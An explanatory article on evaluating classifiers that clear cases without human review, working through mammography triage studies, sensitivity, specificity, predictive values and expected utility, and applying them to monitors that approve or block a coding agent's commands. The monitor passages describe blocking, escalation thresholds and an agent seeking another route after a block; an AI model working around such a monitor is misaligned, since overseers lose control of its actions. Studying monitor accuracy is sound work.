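# Evaluating classifiers that clear cases without human review: sensitivity, specificity and expected utility, from mammography to AI monitors

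## What is a rule-out classifier, and how is its accuracy usually measured?

A rule-out classifier is an automated test whose negative result removes a case from human review. The best-studied example comes from breast screening. Software scores each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) for signs of cancer and marks the least suspicious ones as normal, and no radiologist looks at them. This saves labour because nearly all the women who attend screening are healthy and radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had received European certification to work in this way, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). American practice is more cautious. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues note in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*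 (2026) that the imaging devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly help a radiologist to read an image or to choose which image to read first.

Software development now has a similar arrangement. A coding agent is an AI model that writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Either the user or a second model can approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a product that uses a second model, a classifier that lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. A monitor is an automated system that judges an AI system's outputs or actions and lets them through, blocks them or passes them on for further review. A cleared case is one that a classifier or monitor lets through and that no human then examines.

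### Three workflows

Systems that clear cases differ in what happens to the cases they do not clear.

In a *clear-and-read* workflow, software clears some cases and a human judges the rest. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that tested this workflow alongside ordinary reading without software. The software gave each of 31,301 screening examinations a risk category from 1 to 10. It labelled the 19,917 examinations in categories 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read each of the other 11,384. An examination counted as positive only if the software flagged the images and the radiologists then judged them suspicious. Mastrianni and colleagues call this rule "believe the negative", because a negative from either the machine or the human makes the final result negative. The opposite rule is rule-in,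 or "believe the positive", in which a positive from the machine is enough to call the patient back.

A *clear-and-block* workflow has no human in it, so the monitor's flag is final and nobody corrects its false alarms. Claude Code works this way when no user is present. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a blocked command goes back to the agent with a reason, the agent looks for another route, and the software ends the process after too many blocks.

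When a user is present, the same product becomes a *clear-and-escalate* workflow, in which a flagged case reaches a human only under certain conditions, here after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A monitor's escalation rate is the share of all cases it passes to a human or a stronger reviewer. This differs from the share of cases in which the workflow intervenes, because the monitor can block a command without escalating it, and a human can review an escalated command and allow it.

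### One table of 100,000 cases

Every workflow either acts on a case, by calling the woman back or stopping the command, or lets it go. Each case also has a real status, its ground truth, which somebody has to establish by a procedure more reliable than the test being evaluated. Combining the two outcomes with the two possible statuses gives a table with four cells.

The figures below describe ordinary American screening, with one radiologist per mammogram and no software. They come from a US study of 26,540 mammograms that Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, reanalysed. In that study 0.7% of cases were cancers, and the radiologists caught 90.6% of the cancers and let go 93.5% of the healthy cases. Scaled to 100,000 cases and rounded to whole people, that gives:

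| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 634 (true positives) | 6,455 (false positives) | 7,089 |
| Let go | 66 (false negatives) | 92,845 (true negatives) | 92,911 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are truly diseased | 700 / 100,000 | 0.7% |
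| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the workflow catches | 634 / 700 | 90.6% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy cases that the workflow lets go | 92,845 / 99,300 | 93.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of cases acted on that prove diseased | 634 / 7,089 | 8.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cases let go that are healthy | 92,845 / 92,911 | 99.93% |
| Positive rate | Share of all cases that the workflow acts on | 7,089 / 100,000 | 7.1% |
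| Detection rate | Share of all cases acted on and truly diseased | 634 / 100,000 | 0.63% |

Two further terms are complements of these. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 6.5%, and the false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity, here 9.4%. (Fan and colleagues give the positive predictive value as 9.18%. A prevalence of 0.72%, which rounds to 0.7%, would account for the difference.)

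Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the first table, so neither calculation depends on the ratio of sick to healthy people in a study. Predictive values do depend on that ratio, because they are calculated from a row, which includes both groups. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warn that prevalence in a study is often artificial, because the researcher decides how many sick and healthy people to include. For example, Mastrianni and colleagues randomly discarded healthy images from one collection until about 30% of those left showed cancer. With that mix, the radiologists in the table would have a positive predictive value of 86% instead of 9%, with no change in their skill.

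The negative predictive value needs particular care because it is almost automatically high when disease is rare. A machine that cleared every woman without looking at her mammogram would have a negative predictive value of 99.3%. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, tabulate the four cells for eleven studies of automated sorting, including one of about a million chest X-rays in India. In that study the software cleared 99.8% of the images, and 99.9% of the cleared images were normal. But it also cleared 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal images, so its sensitivity was only 67%. These counts may themselves be unreliable, since Vasilev and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias, partly because the cases may not all have had the same reference standard.

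Any of these measures can describe either the classifier alone or the whole workflow, and in a clear-and-read workflow the two values can differ widely. The Córdoba software flagged 36.4% of examinations, but the workflow called back only 5.5% of the women. The trial also ran ordinary double reading, without software, on the same examinations, and the two strategies together found 252 cancers. The software alone flagged 241 of these, a sensitivity of 95.6%. The workflow caught 228, or 90.5%, because the radiologists dismissed 13 of the flagged cancers. But they also dismissed most of the false alarms, which raised specificity from about 64% for the software to about 95% for the workflow. A clear-and-block workflow has no review of flagged cases, so its sensitivity and specificity are the same as the monitor's.

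"Recall" has different meanings in radiology and machine learning. In radiology, it means calling a patient back, and radiologists usually want less of it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German screening, uses it for a woman's return for ultrasound or other tests after a consensus conference has found her images suspicious. The recall rate is therefore the positive rate, which is 7.1% in the table. In machine learning, "recall" means sensitivity, which is 90.6% in the same table, and engineers want it to be higher. Anthropic uses the word in this sense when it reports recall on dangerous commands.

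### Reading a point on an ROC plot

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot puts the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The radiologists in the table are a single point on this plot, with a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a sensitivity of 90.6%. A perfect test would be in the top left corner. A test that cleared every case would be at the bottom left, and one that flagged every case would be at the top right. A test that flagged cases at random would fall somewhere on the diagonal between those two corners.

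Most classifiers produce a score, and the people who deploy one choose the threshold below which it clears a case. Moving the threshold moves the point. Mastrianni and colleagues ran a publicly available mammography algorithm on 390 images, 119 of them cancerous, and tried three thresholds:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Position on the plot (across, up) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.3% | 30%, 72.3% |
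| 50% | 85% | 50%, 85% |
| 10% | 98% | 90%, 98% |

Joining the points for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area was 0.789 for this algorithm, against 0.847 for a curve fitted to the radiologists' results. But a deployed classifier runs at one threshold, and the area averages over all of them, including ones that nobody would use. For ruling out, the useful part of the curve is usually the upper right, where the classifier clears few cases and rarely clears a cancer. If the 98% sensitivity and 10% specificity in the last row held in ordinary screening, the algorithm would clear 9,944 of the 100,000 women in the table, 14 of them with cancer.

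Human readers also have thresholds. Mastrianni and colleagues observe that these vary from person to person and shift with the prevalence of the disease and with how serious the reader considers each kind of error. Two radiologists with equal skill can therefore be at different points on the same curve.

If one point on the plot lies above and to the left of another, it is better, because it has more true positives and fewer false positives. If it lies below and to the left, it misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms, and you can't tell from the plot alone which is better. Applying a rule-out classifier to cases that radiologists have already read moves their point down and to the left.

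### Why the truth about negative cases is usually missing

The bottom row of the 100,000-case table is hard to fill in. A woman whom the clinic calls back gets further tests and, if they look bad, a biopsy, which determines whether she has cancer. Fan and colleagues point out that a woman who isn't called back usually gets no follow-up examination. Grunau and Linn add that giving everybody the definitive test is often unfeasible and unethical. In the table, for example, finding the 66 missed cancers by biopsy would mean operating on 92,911 apparently healthy women, about 1,400 for each cancer.

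Researchers usually rely on later tests to decide whether an image counts as cancerous. In data from Emory University in Atlanta, Mastrianni and colleagues counted an image as cancerous if a biopsy within 180 days found cancer, and as healthy if the woman had a negative screening result within 500 days. They excluded patients whose status they could not establish, such as those with no later examination. For data from Stockholm, they counted an examination as positive if cancer was found within 730 days. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography (2022)* uses windows of 12 months for American women and 24 months for British women. A longer window turns more apparent true negatives into misses, including some tumours that nobody could have seen on the original image, so sensitivities measured with different windows are not directly comparable.

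Another shortcut is to treat the radiologists' own findings as the truth. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which software could have saved about 70% of human reading while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. That figure covers only cancers that screening had already found, so it excludes any tumour that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

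The Córdoba trial did better, because two radiologists working without the software read every examination it had cleared. They found 11 cancers among the 19,917 cleared cases. Eleven is a minimum, because the trial could not assess interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

The gap is wider for AI agents. Once a monitor approves a command, the command runs, and ordinarily nobody checks whether it should have. Anthropic could assemble only 52 real dangerous actions for its tests, because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session, and someone had to capture and label it. A missed tumour is usually discovered eventually, but nobody may ever notice that an agent copied a password to the wrong place. In a clear-and-block workflow, even the top row can be uncertain, because a blocked command never runs and so has no outcome to examine.

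Suppose a clinic verifies the results of all 7,089 women it calls back and none of the others. It knows its positive rate, detection rate and positive predictive value exactly, but not how many of the remaining 92,911 women have cancer. If 200 of them do instead of 66, specificity stays at 93.5% but sensitivity drops from 90.6% to 76%. The clinic's records of the women it called back would be the same in both cases.

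## Why must sensitivity fall and specificity rise when cases are removed?

Researchers usually test a rule-out classifier on mammograms that radiologists read years earlier. They run the software on the images, count every image it clears as negative, and keep the radiologist's original decision for the rest. In such a test, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same, and specificity can only rise or stay the same, however good or bad the software is. Fan and colleagues raised this objection to the published mammography studies.

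### The proof

Let R be the set of cases the reader called positive and C the set the classifier flags. The workflow acts only on cases in both sets.

1. Every case in both sets is in R. The classifier can take cases off the reader's list of positives but can't add any.
2. The diseased cases on the new list are therefore a subset of the diseased cases on the old one, so the number of true positives stays level or drops.
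3. The same holds for the healthy cases, so the number of false positives stays level or drops.
4. The totals of diseased and healthy people don't depend on who reads the images. Sensitivity is true positives divided by a fixed total, so it can't rise. Specificity is one minus false positives divided by a fixed total, so it can't fall.

Sensitivity stays the same only if the classifier flags every diseased case that the reader caught, and specificity only if it flags every one of the reader's false alarms.

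These steps apply even to a classifier that clears cases at random, so a rise in specificity is not evidence that a classifier can recognise a healthy breast. Suppose a clinic clears half of the 100,000 women in the earlier table by tossing a coin. On average, the radiologists then catch 317 cancers instead of 634 and raise about 3,228 false alarms instead of 6,455. Specificity rises from 93.5% to almost 97%. If the clinic clears everybody, specificity is 100%.

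The first step assumes that radiologists judge the remaining cases exactly as they did before, which Fan and colleagues call "consistent behavior." A radiologist who knows that software has removed the easy images might recall a woman she would otherwise have cleared. That woman would be on the new list but not the old one, and the proof would fail. The assumption holds automatically in a simulation, which reuses recorded decisions. Whether it holds in a working clinic is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

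### Two studies that replayed old readings

The 100,000-case table is based on a US study, Adam Yala and colleagues' *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (2019). The team trained a model to identify cancer-free mammograms and tested it on images from other women, taking the cancer outcomes from a regional tumour registry.

| | Radiologists alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|
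| Mammograms read | 26,540 | 21,420 |
| Cancers caught, of 191 | 173 | 172 |
| Sensitivity | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| False alarms, of 26,349 healthy | 1,724 | 1,535 |
| Specificity | 93.5% | 94.2% |

The software cleared 5,120 mammograms, or 19.3%. The radiologists had also cleared 4,930 of these, so removing them saved reading time without changing sensitivity or specificity. Both measures changed only because of the other 190, which the radiologists had flagged. Of these, 189 were false alarms and one was a cancer.

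Clearing 5,120 mammograms at random would have avoided about 333 false alarms and raised specificity to 94.7%, more than the software achieved, but it would also have lost about 33 cancers. The software did worse than chance on specificity, so its skill lies entirely in how little sensitivity it gave up. Yala and colleagues nevertheless report the gain in specificity as a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002). In this design, clearing even one false alarm raises specificity, so they were testing for an increase that was almost certain to occur.

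*A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2024) used the same design on two American datasets and one British one. Whiterabbit.ai, which was developing the software, funded the work. The British rows below give the final decision after more than one reader had seen the images.

| Dataset | Share cleared | Sensitivity before and after | Specificity before and after | Share of false alarms avoided |
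|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 (101 cancers) | 41.6% | 94.1%, 94.1% | 88.9%, 92.4% | 31.1% |
| US 2 (330 cancers) | 19.5% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 88.8%, 90.2% | 11.9% |
| UK (595 cancers) | 36.8% | 92.8%, 92.4% | 97.1%, 97.6% | 17.1% |

Specificity rose in all three datasets, as it had to. In each one, the software avoided a smaller share of the false alarms than the share of mammograms it cleared, so here too, clearing the same share at random would have raised specificity more. The software's achievement was again in how little sensitivity it lost. Across the three datasets, it cleared only two cancers that the readers had caught, both in British data.

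An earlier version of the study, *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, expresses the subset argument as a multiplication. The workflow's sensitivity equals the reader's sensitivity times the share of the reader's catches that the software also flags. In the British data that is 92.8% times 99.6%, or 92.4%. The share can't exceed 100%, so the workflow's sensitivity can't exceed the reader's. In the first American dataset the software flagged all 95 of the cancers that readers caught, but with so few cancers the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 96.2% to 100%, which is compatible with a true loss of nearly 4% of the cancers that radiologists catch.

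### What a non-inferiority margin assumes

Since sensitivity can't rise in these studies, researchers use a non-inferiority test to try to show that it hasn't fallen by much. They choose the largest tolerable loss in advance, called the margin, and then test whether the data rule out a loss that large. If they do, the new workflow counts as "non-inferior".

Yala and colleagues chose a non-inferiority margin of 5%. If this means five percentage points of sensitivity, it equals between nine and ten of the 191 cancers, so a workflow that truly lost nine of them would still qualify as non-inferior. Pedemonte and colleagues also used 5% for sensitivity, and they used 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations for the detection rate. They put American screening at more than 38 million examinations a year. At that volume, the detection-rate margin would allow a loss of up to about 9,500 cancers a year,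 though their results point to a much smaller loss.

Other studies use different margins. A Swedish trial of about 105,900 women allowed a margin of 20% on interval cancers, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). In that trial, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

A margin of this kind is a strange way to value missed cancers, because those within the margin count for nothing, while no number of avoided false alarms can make up for exceeding it. The margin also stays the same whether the workflow spares 200 women a needless callback or 20,000. Five per cent may be a sensible limit for some programmes, but neither study derives it from the harm a missed cancer does to a patient.

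Summaries then tend to omit that sensitivity was preserved only within a margin. Pedemonte and colleagues describe sensitivity as "maintained", including in the British data, where it fell. *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload*, a trade-press report by Yee, quotes Yala's team as concluding that the model "did not impact sensitivity", although it had cleared a cancer that a radiologist had caught. The loss was one cancer in 173, and the margin would have allowed several more.

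### Predictive values as a remedy

In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that software triage halves radiologists' workload "without compromising detection". They recommend that studies report sensitivity, recall and the number of human readings side by side. This is better than reporting a single figure, but it doesn't tell readers whether the gains in some measures outweigh the loss in another.

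One alternative is to compare predictive values. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Biggerstaff, 2000) showed that a test can have higher positive and negative predictive values than a competitor despite having a lower sensitivity or a lower specificity. The method uses two straight lines through the reader's point on the ROC plot.

The first line runs from the bottom left corner through the reader's point. Its slope is the positive likelihood ratio, L₊, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. If there are Q healthy people per diseased person, the positive predictive value is L₊ / (L₊ + Q), so it is the same everywhere on the line and higher to the left of it. Random clearing moves the reader's point down the line towards the corner, so the positive predictive value doesn't change.

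The second line runs to the top right corner. Its slope is the negative likelihood ratio, L₋, which is the false-negative rate divided by specificity. The negative predictive value is Q / (L₋ + Q), and points above the line have a higher negative predictive value than the reader's. For a good reader the line is nearly flat, so it dips only slightly to the left of the reader's point. This leaves a thin wedge where sensitivity is a little lower than the reader's but both predictive values are higher.

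The wedge is easier to understand if we divide patients into two groups, those called back and those let go. The classifier moves some patients from the first group to the second. The positive predictive value rises if cancer is rarer among the moved patients than in the original callback group, and the negative predictive value rises if it is rarer among them than among the patients already let go.

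Suppose a reader flags 60 of 100 women with cancer and 200 of 1,000 healthy women. Of the 840 women not flagged, 40 have cancer, or 4.8%. Software then clears 101 of the flagged women, one with cancer and 100 without. Only about 1% of these women have cancer, so adding them to the unflagged group lowers its cancer rate to 4.4%, or 41 of 941. The positive predictive value rises from 23% to 37% and the negative predictive value from 95.2% to 95.6%, while sensitivity drops from 60% to 59%.

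Improving the negative predictive value is much harder when the radiologists are good. In Yala's data, there were only 18 cancers among the 24,643 mammograms the radiologists cleared, or 7.3 per 10,000. The software cleared 190 mammograms that they had flagged, and one of these had cancer, a rate about seven times as high. The positive predictive value therefore rose from 9.1% to 10.1%, but the negative predictive value fell slightly, with 7.7 cancers per 10,000 cleared mammograms. To lose one cancer and still improve the negative predictive value, the software would have had to avoid about 1,370 of the 1,724 false alarms, but it avoided only 189.

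Fan and colleagues also checked other thresholds. They resampled the data at random 5,000 times (bootstrapping) and counted how often both predictive values were better than those of the radiologists alone. The table below gives their results and, for comparison, the specificity that random clearing would have produced.

| Share cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Specificity with random clearing | Chance that both predictive values are higher |
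|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 36.4% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 13.2% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 53.9% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 0% |

They conclude that the remedy leaves this study as ambiguous as before, since one predictive value rises and the other falls. They add that the positive predictive value must rise if the software does better than guessing. Strictly, the software has to do better than guessing on the patients whom the reader called back, which good performance on all patients doesn't guarantee.

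The remedy also needs the cancer rate in the let-go pile, which most screening programmes don't have. Cancer status is known for the patients who move between piles, because the radiologists had called them all back and the clinic had examined them. Yala's team could get the let-go pile's rate from the tumour registry. Fan and colleagues couldn't calculate the negative predictive value for a Norwegian study of 122,969 mammograms that reported no specificity. This is one reason they prefer expected utility, which explicitly weighs misses against false alarms.

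### When software and reader make the same mistakes

The proof shows that sensitivity falls and specificity rises, but not by how much. The size of each change depends on whether the software and the reader tend to be wrong about the same patients.

Suppose the reader and the classifier each detect cancer in 90 of the same 100 women with the disease. The table shows two ways their results might overlap. In the first, their errors are unrelated, and in the second (in brackets), they mostly miss the same women.

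| | Reader positive | Reader negative |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 81 (88) | 9 (2) |
| Classifier clears | 9 (2) | 1 (8) |

The workflow detects cancer only in the women in the top left cell, so its sensitivity is 81% in the first case and 88% in the second. The reader and the classifier are each as accurate in the second case as in the first, but more of the cancers the classifier misses are ones the reader would have missed anyway.

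The effect is the opposite for healthy women. Suppose the reader wrongly calls back 100 out of 1,000, and the classifier flags 500 for the reader and clears the rest. If their errors are unrelated, the classifier flags 50 of the reader's 100 false alarms, and specificity rises from 90% to 95%. If the same odd-looking but harmless tissue misleads both, the classifier might flag 90 of the 100, and specificity reaches only 91%. This is why the software in the studies above avoided fewer false alarms than random clearing would have. Yala's model cleared 19% of all mammograms but only 11% of the radiologists' false alarms.

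The share of patients whom both tests call positive is the product of their separate rates plus a covariance term, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) pools eleven studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in a fetus, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. Each sign alone detects about a third of cases. If the signs were unrelated, requiring both would detect 12.3%. Including their overlap raises that estimate to 28.3% and lowers specificity from 99.6% to 97.4%. In the paper's other example, two tests for streptococcal throat infection, the overlap was weak and including it hardly changed the estimates. Predicting a workflow's accuracy by multiplying the published figures for its parts assumes there is no such overlap.

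Mastrianni and colleagues prove the general result for tests that give scores. They fix the classifier's threshold, let the reader's threshold vary, and trace the ROC curve of the combined workflow. The curve stops at the classifier's own false-positive rate, since the workflow can't raise a false alarm on a case the classifier has cleared. They measure performance by the area under this shortened curve, and prove that the area grows when the classifier's and reader's scores are more strongly correlated on diseased cases and shrinks when they are more strongly correlated on healthy ones. They credit C. Shen with noticing both effects in a 2008 paper.

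Among diseased patients, let a be the share that the classifier clears, b the share that the reader would clear, and c the share that both would clear. The workflow catches the remaining share, 1 − a − b + c. In the table above, that is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.81, or 0.88 when c is 0.08. The individual accuracies fix a and b, so correlation affects the result only through c, which grows as correlation increases. For healthy patients, the same formula gives the false-positive rate, so a larger c does harm by raising it. Mastrianni and colleagues work this out for several families of copulas, functions that combine two separate score distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. The effects reverse for rule-in, where a positive from either the classifier or the reader is enough.

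They then examined three collections of mammograms. In all three, the correlation was stronger on cancers than on healthy images, which is the favourable pattern for ruling out.

| Collection | Correlation on cancers | Correlation on healthy images | Better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory University, Atlanta | 0.40 | 0.09 | Radiologists |
| Karolinska, Stockholm | 0.67 | 0.07 | Software |
| Radboud University, Netherlands | 0.45 | 0.29 | Software |

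On the Emory images, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. With the software, the workflow's sensitivity and specificity were 62.2% and 93.4% at the strictest threshold, 69.7% and 88.2% at the next, and 76.5% and 78.2% at the last. Both predictive values improved only at the last threshold, where the software clears few images. The sensitivity of 76.5% there is higher than the radiologists' 76.3%, which the subset proof shows is impossible. The 76.3% is probably an error, because 91 of the 119 cancers gives 76.5% and no whole number of cancers gives 76.3%.

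In Stockholm, both predictive values improved at every threshold. At a threshold that cleared about half of the healthy examinations, sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any category of breast density. Specificity rose from 88.3% to 95.4% for the least dense breasts and from 89.3% to 93.6% for the densest.

The software in the Stockholm study was good, but the criterion was also easier to meet there. The reader caught only 66% of the cancers found within two years, so the cases the reader cleared already included many cancers. Each percentage point of specificity gained could therefore offset a loss of up to 0.38 points of sensitivity without lowering the negative predictive value, compared with 0.10 points in Yala's data. A less sensitive reader, or a longer follow-up that finds more missed cancers, makes a rule-out device look better by this criterion.

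The Radboud collection has only 150 women, half of them with cancer, but its twelve radiologists rated each case from 0 to 100, which is enough detail to draw a reader's full ROC curve. For the other two collections, Mastrianni and colleagues had to infer the reader's curve from a single point by assuming it had the same shape as the software's. The correlations for those two collections are also rough because the radiologists' ratings were coarse. On the Radboud data, the software and a typical radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the software alone.

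### When a monitor replaces the human

If the software alone does better than the software and human together, a clinic or developer might remove the human, leaving a clear-and-block workflow. The subset proof doesn't apply to this workflow, because it acts on every case the classifier flags, including cases the human would have let go.

Detection can then rise. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* simulated three workflows on 18,421 mammograms with 105 cancers, of which two radiologists had found 68. A workflow that only removed cases from those original readings could have found at most 68. With software as an additional reader or in a hybrid form of triage, the number found rose to between 84 and 101. One workflow found 100 cancers with 69.5% fewer human readings.

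For an AI agent's commands, the outcome depends on whether the user or the monitor makes the final decision. Suppose a user used to approve every command, and a monitor now clears the safe-looking ones and passes the rest to the same user. If the user decides as before, the proof holds, and the new workflow can't stop anything that the user would have allowed. If the monitor's block is final, the workflow can stop commands that the user would have allowed. A user who approves hundreds of commands a day might stop 60 out of 100 dangerous ones, and a monitor might stop 80, including 30 that the user would have approved. The monitor might also block fewer harmless commands than the user did, or many more, so sensitivity and specificity can both rise, both fall, or move in opposite directions.

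## How does expected utility combine the two changes into one number?

Rule-out software reduces false alarms but causes some cancers to be missed, so judging it requires deciding how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth. The expected-utility method makes that decision explicit. The evaluator gives each of the four possible outcomes a value, multiplies each value by how often the outcome occurs, and adds the results. Fan and colleagues, four researchers at the FDA and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara, posted their version for rule-out devices in November 2023 and revised it in October 2024.

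### From four values to one ratio

Suppose a clinic scores outcomes in points. A healthy woman scores 0 if she is cleared and −1 if she is called back. A woman with cancer scores −200 if the clinic misses it and −38 if the clinic catches it, because she still has cancer. These values are invented, but the 162-point gap between the last two is realistic. Fan and colleagues use that weight for American screening, taking it from an earlier estimate based on how radiologists behave.

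In the table of 100,000 women, the clinic caught 634 cancers, missed 66 and raised 6,455 false alarms, for a total of −43,747 points. If it had called nobody back, it would have missed all 700 cancers and scored −140,000. Reading the mammograms therefore gained 96,253 points. A shorter way to get the same number is to multiply the 634 cancers caught by 162 points and subtract one point for each of the 6,455 false alarms.

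The shortcut works for any values of the four outcomes. Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity, F the false-positive rate, and V the value of an outcome (TP for a true positive, and so on).

1. The four outcomes occur with probabilities p × Se (true positive), p × (1 − Se) (false negative), (1 − p) × F (false positive) and (1 − p) × (1 − F) (true negative).
2. Multiplying each by its value and collecting terms gives: expected utility = [p × V(FN) + (1 − p) × V(TN)] + p × Se × [V(TP) − V(FN)] − (1 − p) × F × [V(TN) − V(FP)].
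3. The first bracket is the value of letting everybody go. It depends on the patients and on the four values, but not on who or what reads the images. It is therefore the same for every workflow on the same cases, and it cancels when we subtract one workflow's utility from another's.
4. Only the last two brackets affect the comparison. Dividing one by the other gives the relative utility, U = [V(TP) − V(FN)] / [V(TN) − V(FP)]. This is how many times more it matters to decide a diseased case correctly than a healthy one.

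A clinic's staff can therefore disagree about all four values and still rank workflows in the same order, as long as they agree on U. Fan and colleagues simplify by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how often it occurs, so the thousandth false alarm is as bad as the first. The formula also gives every missed cancer the same weight, whether slow-growing or aggressive.

### Two versions of the score

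The gain over letting everybody go is in arbitrary points, and there are two convenient ways to rescale it.

The first is to divide it by the gain from a perfect workflow, one that catches every cancer and raises no false alarms. With Q healthy people per diseased person, this gives

**score = Se − (Q / U) × F**

Fan and colleagues divide a workflow's points by the points a perfect workflow would gain, and call the result the iso-utility intercept. A perfect workflow scores 1 and a workflow that calls nobody back scores 0. In the 100,000-woman table, a perfect workflow would gain 700 × 162 = 113,400 points, so the radiologists' score is 96,253 / 113,400, or 0.849.

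The second version uses the detection rate, D, and the positive rate, R. False positives make up a share R − D of all cases. Measured in false alarms, the gain per case is U × D − (R − D), which equals (1 + U) × D − R. Dividing by 1 + U gives

**score = D − R / (1 + U)**

This is the detection rate minus one cancer for every 163 women called back. For the same table it is 0.00634 − 0.07089 / 163, or about 5.9 per 1,000 women. When workflows are tested on the same cases, the two versions always rank them in the same order, because the second is the first multiplied by p × U / (1 + U). But the second uses neither sensitivity nor prevalence, so a clinic can calculate it without following up the women it did not call back.

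### The break-even ratio

When software only removes callbacks, the formula reduces to a subtraction. Each avoided false alarm adds one point and each lost cancer costs U points. The software therefore helps only if

**false alarms avoided / cancers lost > relative utility**

A related conference paper, *Use of equivalent relative utility to evaluate artificial intelligence-based rule-out devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), used this ratio itself as the measure. A clinic that rejects the figure of 162 can compare the ratio with its own figure, whereas it would have to recalculate the score. If the software loses no cancers, any avoided false alarm is a pure gain and the relative utility doesn't matter.

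Clearing women at random would remove about 10 false alarms for every cancer it missed that radiologists would have detected, because radiologists produce false alarms and detected cancers in that ratio in the table. With a relative utility of 162, useful software has to remove more than 162 false alarms for each such cancer it misses among the women radiologists would have called back, about 16 times the ratio for random clearing.

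On the ROC plot, all points with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with slope Q / U, and any point above the line through the reader's own point is an improvement. In the US study from which the table comes, *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, the slope is 0.85, so each percentage point of specificity gained can offset a loss of up to 0.85 points of sensitivity. The utility test requires 162 avoided false alarms for each lost cancer, while keeping the negative predictive value from falling requires about 1,370. More software can pass the utility test, but only because the evaluator has counted a missed cancer as equal to 162 false alarms. If the evaluator counted it as equal to more than about 1,370, the utility test would be the stricter one.

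### One lost cancer decides the US result

With the software at its main threshold, the US study had 189 fewer false alarms, and one fewer cancer was found. The ratio of 189 is above the required 162. (The rounded percentages in the published paper would give about 199.) If each cancer found adds 162 points and each false alarm subtracts one, the radiologists alone gained 173 × 162 − 1,724 = 26,302 points, and with the software they gained 172 × 162 − 1,535 = 26,329. The score rises from 0.850 to 0.851.

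Fan and colleagues also calculated the score at the other thresholds that Yala's team reported. The table gives the score at each threshold, its 95% interval and the share of 5,000 bootstrap resamples in which the software raised expected utility. In every row except the 19.3% row, the counts are the ones that best fit the published percentages, and the number of false alarms could be off by about 13 in either direction.

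| Share cleared | Cancers lost | False alarms avoided | Ratio | Score (95% interval) | Chance that utility is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.850 (0.806–0.890) | – |
| 10% | 1 | 117 | 117 | 0.849 (0.803–0.890) | 36.5% |
| 19.3% | 1 | 189 | 189 | 0.851 (0.806–0.895) | 72.1% |
| 20% | 2 | 222 | 111 | 0.847 (0.801–0.888) | 40.9% |
| 30% | 5 | 354 | 71 | 0.835 (0.787–0.882) | 12.5% |
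| 40% | 9 | 512 | 57 | 0.819 (0.768–0.865) | 1.6% |
| 50% | 15 | 670 | 45 | 0.793 (0.737–0.845) | 0.0% |
| 70% | 28 | 1,013 | 36 | 0.736 (0.676–0.796) | 0.0% |
| 90% | 70 | 1,408 | 20 | 0.529 (0.460–0.599) | 0.0% |

Only the main threshold beats the radiologists alone, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the data don't show a significant improvement at any threshold.

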